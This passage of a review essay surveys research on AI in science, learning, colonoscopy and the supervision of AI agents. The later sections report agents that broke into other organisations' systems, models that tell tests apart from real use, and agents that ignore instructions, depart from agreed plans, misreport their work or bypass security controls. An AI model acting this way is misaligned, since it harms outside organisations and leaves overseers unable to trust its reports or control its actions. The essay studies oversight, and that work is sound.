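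Existing checks catch few invented references. When Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv papers into journals, 85 per cent of the invented references were still there after peer review. Software can help, but Badalova and Mayr found that the most sensitive of five tools flagged 36 of 71 genuine references as well as 32 of 33 faulty ones. If its error rates were the same on ordinary papers with four invented references per thousand, an editor would get about 500 false alarms for every four correct ones, the same problem as with the sepsis alerts.

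The references also provide some evidence that language models themselves narrow the range of scientists cited. When an invented reference named a real scientist, that person had on average 69 per cent more publications than those cited in comparable genuine references. The genuine references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent scientists. If models suggested those too, they are directing readers to scientists who already have many, though Zhao and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

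### Agents with unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not published, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the language model, and separate funds for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

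The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the researchers' own, then dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Both spent less than half of their language-model budget.

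Automatic reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but did not redesign the experiments. The reviews listed fatal problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Dreyfus had expected programs to have this difficulty in telling the essential from the incidental.

The study covered only two papers, and the graders had their own answers to defend and knew that a machine had written the results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures, but they have not yet run their planned tests of newer models. The study also lacks a human comparison. The original researchers had worked for months, and nobody tested what a capable doctoral student could do in six days. Still, the agents stopped with money left and drafts that their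 own reviewer had rejected, so lack of resources does not explain the result well.

### A puzzle about bacteria

Language models have done better when scientists asked them for ideas and tested the ideas themselves. In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose hypotheses, criticise one another's proposals and rank them. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tried it on a question his team had worked on for about a decade.

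The team studied pieces of DNA that turn up in many species of bacteria. These pieces make their own protein shells but need a tail from a virus to get into a new cell. Each virus infects only a narrow range of bacteria, so it was unclear how the same piece could reach so many species. The team had found, but not yet published, that the shells leave the cell without tails and pick them up outside, from viruses that infect different species. Within two days the co-scientist proposed five hypotheses and ranked this explanation first. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

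*New Scientist* later reported that the system had received the team's 2023 paper, which showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. Penadés agreed that all the parts of the answer had been published separately and said the system had put them together. His team had assumed that the shells could take tails only inside the same cell, and the system may have succeeded because it worked without that assumption.

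The scientists supplied the question, most of the relevant facts and the experiments that showed which of the five hypotheses was right. The system made a real contribution by proposing a combination that experts with the same facts had taken years to reach. Penadés said that another of the five hypotheses was new to his team, who began to investigate it. However, one success chosen for an announcement does not show how often the system's first choice is wrong. The case fits the results of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents were better at proposing ideas than at finding out whether they were true.

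### The case for refusing

Some academics want universities to keep AI tools out altogether. In June 2025, 31 of them, including the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij of Radboud University, published an open letter to Dutch universities, *Stop het onkritisch invoeren van AI-technologieën in het hoger onderwijs* ("Stop the uncritical introduction of AI technologies in higher education"). Its nearly 1,400 signatories ask universities to resist AI in their own software, ban it in student assignments and reconsider their financial ties with AI companies. In *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, Guest, Suarez and colleagues extend the case with four independent arguments.

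Critics who argue from integrity say that a language model imitates scholarly writing without regard for truth, so its output is at best true by accident and lacks proper sources. The counts of invented references support the complaint about sources, but "by accident" is too strong. Luck does not explain why a model names the right diagnosis in most written cases, even if nobody can trace how it got there.

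The signatories also argue that AI damages skills. In their view, higher education is meant to teach people to deal with unsolved problems, not to solve set problems quickly. A student who submits an essay written by a model misses the practice of writing it. Experiments on learning would be needed to establish how much students lose this way.

The signatories also object to dependence on companies. They compare the AI industry with tobacco and oil, and object that universities give money and data to firms whose interests conflict with the universities'. The comparison gives universities a good reason not to let companies fund research on their own products, but it does not show that the products are harmful. A university could meet much of the objection to dependence by running openly available models on its own computers, though this would not address the arguments about integrity and skills.

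Finally, the signatories object to the terminology. "Artificial intelligence" is the name of an academic field, and they accuse companies of exploiting its vagueness to sell products. Guest and colleagues add that expressions such as "generative AI" dazzle people and deflect scrutiny. The terminology matters when interpreting the study of 41 million papers, which counts both chatbots and a statistical technique from 1901 as AI, because a finding about one may not hold for the other.

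### A reply and a middle position

*Allow the adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), an open letter from July, has one signatory, the researcher Rune Norderhaug. It repeats parts of the first letter, including the call for academic freedom, but rejects the claim that AI necessarily harms learning. Norderhaug argues that people have always used outside aids, such as notes, to free their minds for other work. The comparison is only partly apt, because a student who takes notes still has to decide what is important, while one who asks AI for a finished essay delegates that decision too.

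He is more persuasive about disabled students, some of whom rely on transcription and speech software built on neural networks. The Dutch signatories mainly mean chatbots and similar products, but a rule against "AI" in university software could easily cover these aids, so they too need more precise terms. Their demands also conflict in one case, because a lecturer who wants to set an assignment that uses a language model would lose some of the academic freedom they ask universities to strengthen.

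Roberto Trotta, a cosmologist at SISSA in Trieste and Imperial College London, thinks scientists should limit their use of AI rather than reject it. In *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia*, Trotta (2026) accepts that astronomers will need AI to handle the data from new telescopes. A colleague had told him that he could now do in a day what used to take three months. Trotta replies that scientific programming often requires understanding the physics and statistics behind it, so scientists can safely automate only tasks they already know.

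Trotta is most concerned about the next generation. He argues that if students learn to write prompts instead of learning to reason, nobody will be able to supervise the AI agents, and universities may replace doctoral places with cheaper computing credits. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI averaged 2.0 junior members, compared with 2.9 in other teams. This is consistent with AI replacing juniors, but small teams may simply have had more reason to adopt it. Trotta calls for a debate about restraint but does not propose a rule for where it should begin.

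### If the tools were fully accurate

Some of these objections would disappear with better tools. A fully accurate model would not invent references, and an agent with sound scientific judgement would not have written the two rejected papers. Most of the argument from integrity would also no longer apply, although readers would still want to know whose work a result was based on.

The illusion of explanatory depth would remain even if the tool were more reliable, and it might get worse, as Messeri and Crockett expect, because a scientist who never notices the tool making a mistake has fewer chances to discover that she does not understand its answer. Mathematicians already face this problem with machine-made proofs. Supervisors could counter it by asking her to explain the result without the tool.

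The illusion of exploratory breadth might survive, depending on which questions the tools answered accurately. If they were perfect only on questions with plentiful data, scientists would have even more reason to avoid the others. The illusion of objectivity would partly disappear, because a surrogate would represent real farmers well enough if it always answered as they would. Even a perfectly accurate arbiter could not settle which of two sound research proposals deserves the money, because that depends on what people value.

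If a language model were always right, universities would find it harder to give up, so their dependence on companies would become more serious. The argument about skills would be weaker for established researchers, who might no longer need to do by hand what the model could do. It would still hold for students as long as universities wanted them to be able to reason for themselves.

Trotta's claim that academia exists to advance human knowledge does not depend on accuracy. How much it counts against delegation depends on the field. A patient who needs a new antibiotic has little reason to care whether anyone understands how a machine found it, if trials show that it is safe and works. Cosmologists mostly want to understand the universe, so a correct theory that nobody could follow would give them little of what they want.

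## Skills after the AI help is taken away

Researchers can test Bainbridge's worry about operators, and Trotta's about students, by taking the machine away and measuring how well people perform. Two teams have done this with doctors who examine the large bowel, and their results differ.

In a colonoscopy, the doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, small growths on its wall. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. An AI system can analyse the video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

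### The Polish and Norwegian studies

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). Marcin Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on the AI.

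Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They analysed 5,013 examinations and found no significant change between the first and last phases. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the two results do not come from opposing research groups.

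| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Examinations without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Timing of the later examinations | While the doctors used AI on other patients | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Change among experienced doctors | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% |
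| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The odds are the chance of finding something divided by the chance of finding nothing. The odds ratio is the odds after AI divided by the odds before, so 1 means no change. Unlike the Norwegian ratio, the Polish one is adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. A true ratio of 0.8 would be compatible with both studies and would lower a detection rate of 28.4 per cent to about 24 per cent. If both studies measured the same effect, their results would differ this much by chance about 7 times in 100, which is too often to conclude that they contradict each other.

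Pedersen and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a rise of five percentage points while the AI was on, not a loss afterwards. A rough calculation, treating every examination as independent, suggests that with their experienced group they had about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, but only about a one in three chance of detecting a fall of three points. Results also varied widely between individual doctors. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36 to under 29 per cent, while another's rose from 14 to 28.

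The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI. They may have got into the habit of waiting for the AI's box to appear, which need not mean that they had become worse at recognising an adenoma. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. They suggest that the effect seen in Poland might fade once doctors stop using the system altogether.

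The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, which AI is most useful for finding. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent, and much of the gain came from adenomas of 5 mm or less. A doctor who had stopped noticing these could still get the same score on the Norwegian measure. Such a loss might do little harm, since very small adenomas are seldom dangerous. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

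A further difference seems to me more important than it looks in the table.

The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it (26.7 per cent, against 28.3 before). Pedersen and colleagues think that some of them may have disliked the tool, whose sound signal annoyed several doctors. Doctors who ignore an aid are unlikely to lose skill because of it, so these results are weak evidence about doctors who rely on one.

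The rate did rise among the less experienced Norwegians, from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI, and was 36.3 per cent after they gave it up. After the team adjusted for differences between patients, the last figure was no better than the first. But the last phase came about 17 months after the first on average, and trainees might have improved over that time anyway. Without a group of trainees who never had AI, nobody can tell whether these doctors learned less than they would have without it.

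Neither study had such a comparison group. In Poland, anything else that changed between September 2021 and March 2022, such as workload or the mix of patients, could have lowered the rate. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found that their detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this reassuring, though the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

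Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for a year. Both groups would do some examinations without AI during that year, and would continue to do so for several months after the AI group stopped using it. If the AI group got worse and then recovered, the cause was probably habit. If it stayed worse, the doctors had lost skill. If both groups declined, something other than AI was responsible. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 25 per cent, the study would need about 3,400 unaided examinations in each group, and more to allow for differences between doctors.

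### School mathematics

Most experiments with language models have tested people who were still learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost, four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. Pupils practised problems, then took an exam without help.

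One group practised with only notes and a textbook. A second also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used material from teachers and, as Knowledge at Wharton explains, gave hints instead of answers.

Fan (2026) reports the results in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of such experiments. Pupils with GPT Base did 48 per cent better than the textbook group in practice and 17 per cent worse in the exam. These are relative figures, so if the textbook group had averaged 30 marks, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 25. Pupils with GPT Tutor did 127 per cent better than the textbook group in practice and about as well in the exam.

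GPT Tutor therefore seems to have prevented most of the harm, but pupils who more than doubled their practice scores with it showed no measurable gain in the exam. Practice scores alone would have made both chatbots look successful. The trial can't show whether the hints or the teachers' material made the difference, because GPT Tutor had both.

### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked at whether people also stop trying. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments and analysed the results of 1,058. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip any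 problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

| Experiment | People analysed | Final problems solved, AI group and control group | Effect size for solving | Final problems skipped, AI group and control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% and 74% | −0.45 | 20% and 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% and 77% | −0.20 | 10% and 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% and 89% | −0.42 | 8% and 1% |

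The effect sizes are Cohen's *d*, the measure used in the Therabot trial. The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could reach three by copying answers. This excluded 26 per cent of the control group and only 3 per cent of the AI group, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment they based exclusions on a test that everyone took before the AI was available, and the effect shrank by more than half. The remaining difference is one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

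In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who asked for hints. Some of this gap could reflect differences between the people who chose each approach, rather than the effects of hints and answers. People in the AI group who said they had not used the AI solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the control group, although both had worked unaided. The most likely explanation is that abler or keener people chose not to use it.

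### Programmers learning a new library

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a trial for Anthropic in which 52 programmers learned to use a software library that was new to them. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. Fan reports that the assistant did not make its users significantly faster. Anthropic sells AI for programming, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

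The effect size was 0.74, but with only 52 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. Screen recordings suggested that programmers who questioned the assistant and worked through its answers learned about as much as usual, while those who had it write the code learned less. These programmers had also chosen how to use the assistant.

### Brain activity and essays

The study that attracted the most public attention, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), is among the weakest. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues had 54 people write essays in three sessions over four months while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. A third used a language model, a third a search engine and a third neither. The language-model group showed weaker connections between brain regions and were worse at quoting from their own essays. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched between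 using the model and writing unaided. The team called the effect an accumulation of "cognitive debt".

In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that it needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also found that the study gives contradictory accounts of which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session, and does not clearly explain how the team corrected for making up to 1,000 statistical comparisons. With that many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. The search-engine group quoted as well as those who wrote unaided, which does not fit the idea that every outside aid adds to the debt.

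Even if the first three sessions had been flawless, they would show little about lasting harm. People use their leg muscles less in a lift than on the stairs, but recording their muscles in the lift does not show that their legs have become weaker. It is also unsurprising that people cannot quote sentences they did not write. Only the fourth session tested people after the model was taken away, and it split 18 people between two conditions. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* also reported scientists' warnings against reading too much into the experiment.

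### People who kept what they had learned

Other studies found that people did better after using AI, even after it was taken away. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave some students an AI assistant for a learning session and then tested everyone without it. The session alone raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added about a quarter as much again. A smaller advantage remained a week later. Students who had used AI were also more likely to break the rules of the first test. When the researchers left out everyone who admitted doing so, the advantage fell to 0.15 standard deviations, so cheating may explain part of it.

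Fan adds that the lasting gains went mainly to students who had asked the assistant to explain things. Those who had it write text for them lost their advantage once it was taken away. In another trial, 968 people practised responding to somebody in distress while an AI system assessed their attempts and advised them. They improved by nearly a standard deviation on most measures. They did all the practice themselves, whereas the pupils with GPT Base could avoid it.

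The best evidence from a workplace comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied more than 5,000 customer-service workers whose company gave them an AI tool that suggested replies during chats. When the tool broke down, workers who had been using it still dealt with customers faster than before they got it, and the gain was larger for those who had used it longer and followed its suggestions more closely. If they had only relied on the tool without learning from it, they should have returned to their old speed.

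The workers had not been assigned outages at random, and speed is only part of good service. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that following a machine's advice always weakens people. The tool was trained on the company's conversations, including those of its best workers, so it showed newcomers good replies to problems they would see again. Each worker also read the suggestion and decided whether to send it. By contrast, a pupil who copies the answer to one fraction problem learns nothing that helps with the next.

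### Why unaided performance might fall

The simplest explanation for the harmful results is lost practice. Recalling a fact or finding one's own mistake makes practice feel harder but helps people remember, and psychologists call such efforts "desirable difficulties". An assistant that supplies the answer removes them. In the second fractions experiment, the control group had worked through 11 problems by themselves before the final three, while many people in the AI group had hardly worked through any.

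Liu and colleagues suggest that AI also changes how much effort people expect a task to take. Someone who has just watched answers appear within seconds may find two minutes of arithmetic unreasonable and give up. This could explain why the AI group skipped more problems, but in the second experiment they were also less accurate on the problems they attempted. They got about 79 per cent of these right, compared with about 83 per cent for the control group.

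A third possibility is that people become worse at judging their own ability, because they never find out what they can do alone. In a 2025 experiment by Yizhou Fan and colleagues with 117 participants, those who used ChatGPT wrote better essays but learned no more about the subject, and they monitored their own work less. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) raises the possibility of a cycle in which students delegate work, get worse at it, and then need to delegate more. It also found that senior students and experienced AI users were not necessarily more careful.

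Researchers could separate these explanations by having two groups solve the same number of problems alone and giving one group extra problems to solve with AI. If the AI group then did as well as the other group, lost practice would explain the earlier results. If the AI group still gave up sooner, changed expectations would be a better explanation.

### Lost skills and skills never learned

Fifteen minutes with a chatbot cannot make an adult forget fractions, so the effect Liu and colleagues found may be closer to annoyance at losing a tool than to a loss of ability. They tested people immediately after removing the AI and say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. The exams in Turkey also came soon after practice, but a pupil who has failed to learn a topic will not learn it just because time passes.

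A few studies measured the effects after a longer time. André Barcaui gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who studied in the usual way. On an online learning platform, Rismanchian and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release students spent less time on problems that AI could easily answer. They then did worse on supervised tests and better on unsupervised ones, which suggests that some used AI on the unsupervised tests. FutureEd notes that this study, released in June 2026, had not yet been peer reviewed.

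*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users of a practice website improved more slowly if their habits looked more like reliance on AI. The study found no such link among programmers who had qualified for major contests. These contests forbid AI, so they may select people who use it to practise more and exclude people who use it to avoid practising. But the researchers inferred AI use from practice patterns, and slow improvement could also lead people to turn to AI for help.

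Nearly all of these results concern people failing to acquire skills, not losing skills they already had. Of the studies described here, only the colonoscopy studies compared established professionals with their own earlier performance over months. The evidence that AI can slow learning is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it destroys existing skills.

No one knows how often either happens outside experiments. AI companies can see what millions of people ask for, but not what those people can later do alone. In nearly half of one set of 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's Claude, the student gave an instruction and took the result with little further discussion. Fan points out that such a record cannot show whether the student learned anything. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) worked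 out mathematically how delegation could lead to a lasting decline in reasoning, but they call irreversible decline an open question.

### When losing a skill matters

Researchers have had decades to test similar fears about calculators. In *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (1986), Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their skill with pencil and paper. The exception was the fourth grade, at about age nine, when children were still learning the basics and sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils.

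A calculator also leaves more of the work to its user than a chatbot does. A pupil using a calculator to find (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 in a word problem has to work out which numbers to subtract and what to multiply, but could paste the whole question into a chatbot. Many adults can get by while being slow at long division because calculators are cheap and almost never wrong, and because these adults can still tell when an answer is ten times too large. However, as Liu and colleagues point out, a child who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra, which nobody meant to delegate.

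Navigation is a more worrying comparison. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot, in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), tested 50 drivers and found that heavier GPS users had worse spatial memory. They retested 13 of them three years later, and those who had used GPS most had declined most, though 13 people are too few to prove much. For most drivers, the loss would be a nuisance only when the phone battery runs out. But an enemy might jam a warship's signal when the crew most need to know where they are. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, partly for this reason.

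The colonoscopy results allow a similar rough calculation. Suppose that AI adds 9 percentage points to the detection rate when it is on, as in another trial that Sánchez reviews, and that doctors who use it lose 6 points when it is off, as in Poland. A hospital would then find more adenomas overall if it used AI in more than 40 per cent of its examinations. Patients examined without it would still be worse off than before, and a hospital whose doctors gained as little from AI as the experienced Norwegians would have no benefit to offset the loss. Leaving the AI on all the time would not entirely avoid the problem, because the system can mark only what the camera shows, and the doctor still has to look behind the folds of the bowel wall.

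## People supervising AI agents

A doctor who uses AI in a colonoscopy still guides the camera and sees the same picture as the system. Somebody who gives a job to an AI agent may see very little of the work, because the agent chooses its own steps and takes them faster than anyone can read a record of them. The supervisor has to grant permissions, follow the record of the agent's actions and judge the result. In 2026 AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In at least one case, the company didn't realise its agents were responsible until days after the break-in.

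Tests before release cannot replace this supervision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list every sequence of actions open to a system that chooses its own steps. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish more often between a test and real use, so a test can miss what a model would do after release.

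### One task, from plan to result

Suppose the treasurer of a sports club asks an agent to write a program that calculates what each member owes. Approved charges should add to the balance, refunds should reduce it, and cancelled charges shouldn't count, but the agent's program ignores refunds. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted this mistake in a similar billing task in their experiment, *Looks Fine to Me*.

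The treasurer could catch the mistake before the agent starts. Many agents can write out a plan for approval, and a ten-line plan that never mentions refunds will look incomplete to anyone who has done the accounts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. These developers set limits on the agent and worked out the plan with it beforehand, then watched it run and reviewed its code. Even if the plan is good, the agent may depart from it.

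Next, the agent asks to read the membership file and run `python3 setup.py`. The treasurer can see that the job needs the file, but she cannot tell from the command what the script does. If she approves it, she allows whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses the same command to explain this problem. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show a single line of raw command, which few people without technical training can judge.

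A clear request can mislead too. Permission to read members' addresses looks harmless, and so does permission to send an email, but an agent with both can send the addresses to a stranger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more generally that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. No permission request would reveal the missing refunds, because an agent needs the same permission to write incorrect code as correct code.

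While the agent works, the treasurer may notice it opening the wrong folder or trying the same fix for the tenth time, but she is unlikely to notice one missing subtraction among hundreds of lines of commands and code.

That leaves the result to check. The program runs, its tests pass, and a member with a cancelled charge gets the right bill. The mistake appears only if she thinks to try a member with a £40 charge and a £40 refund, which takes a minute. That member should owe nothing but gets a bill for £40.

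### Approval fatigue

People who receive many permission requests tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. The 107 who answered the questions on permissions could choose several answers. Forty-eight per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

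Some users turn off requests for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of problems with AI agents and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the agent acted without requesting approval.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 per cent of its requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because if 95 per cent of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 95 per cent. The important figure is how many harmful requests users approve.

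In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who had no software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group judged every action, and another had a model review them. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

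People who set rules in advance, which should take less of a supervisor's attention, blocked only about 40 per cent of the agent's unrequested actions. People who judged every action blocked roughly 60 per cent, and the model blocked about 54 per cent. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group.

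Fatigue is unlikely to explain all of this, because 18 actions are too few to tire most people. Some participants may have liked what the agent proposed. In ordinary work, unrequested actions are probably much rarer than seven in 18, and long runs of harmless requests give people less reason to look closely.

Knowing the risks of coding agents does not seem to make developers more careful about approving the agents' actions. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70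 per cent) than those who did not (43 per cent), and the gap remained after the team adjusted for how much they used agents.

Quick approval is reasonable for a developer who confines the agent to a closed-off copy of the files. But developers who gave their agents more freedom did not report using more safeguards than other developers did.

### Catching mistakes in finished work

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden mistake that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. The table shows how far participants got in the 71 such tasks with usable results.

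| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the mistake | 35 |
| Recognised the mistake | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more in other ways, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39 per cent. Most people did check, but in 23 tasks they only made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the mistake remained, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

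The 39 per cent figure is weak evidence about agents' mistakes in general, because the researchers chose the mistakes. Participants fixed the refund error in 75 per cent of cases and another error in only 8 per cent. They readily saw that something was wrong when the automatic checks failed visibly. A visible failure seemed to make them more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the finding needs to be replicated.

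To study failures outside the laboratory, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had handled a task. They sorted the 6,623 complaints it found, from 4,367 posts, into 23 kinds. The most common were that the agent kept running without making progress (15 per cent), ignored an explicit instruction (13 per cent) or departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan (12 per cent). In 10 per cent, the agent misreported what it had done, which is a serious problem for a supervisor who reads only its summary.

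The team then had 73 experienced users each rate five kinds of failure. The users tended to expect the more serious kinds, such as bypassing a security control, to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing). These ratings are opinions. The Reddit counts probably understate hidden failures, because users can't report failures they didn't notice.

### Whether a person improves on the machine

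Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in decision tasks. For creating text or images, the estimated effect of combining them was positive but uncertain, and only about a tenth of the results concerned such tasks.

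A supervisor who overrules more right answers than wrong ones makes the results worse. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 cases right and its supervisor overrules ten of its answers. If six of those answers were right and four were wrong, the total falls to 88, even if the supervisor corrects all four errors. A supervisor who knows less than the system has trouble telling which answers to overrule.

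Most of these experiments predate AI agents and usually concerned single answers. Later results are mixed. Doctors who used a diagnostic system in 2025 still scored lower than the system alone. When people judged each action in Yan's experiment, they blocked slightly more than the model did, but the difference could be due to chance. Average accuracy is also an incomplete test of supervision. A company might accept two more small mistakes per hundred tasks if its supervisor prevented one that would have deleted customer records.

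### Whether supervision wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues expect people who supervise agents to get worse at it, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A supervisor needs attention, up-to-date knowledge of what the agent is doing and enough skill to recognise a mistake. But agents produce more than she can read and keep interrupting her with requests, so she takes shortcuts, such as trusting a summary because it is fluent. Like Bainbridge's operators, she also gets less practice.

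They add that companies may treat approvals as evidence that an agent did well and use them to train it. If tired people approve confident plans that are easy to skim, training will produce more such plans, and supervisors will find the agent's mistakes even harder to see.

The article reviews existing research and contains no new data. Its claims about overload and shortcuts have good support, including the experiments and surveys described above. Its claim that people lose skill by supervising agents is an inference from studies of other uses of AI, including the weak brain-activity study of essay writers. To test it, researchers would have to follow supervisors for months and measure what share of mistakes they catch. The team themselves call the training loop only a potential one.

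People can improve within a single session. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their first three solutions had done, and the share of hidden mistakes they fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the rise.

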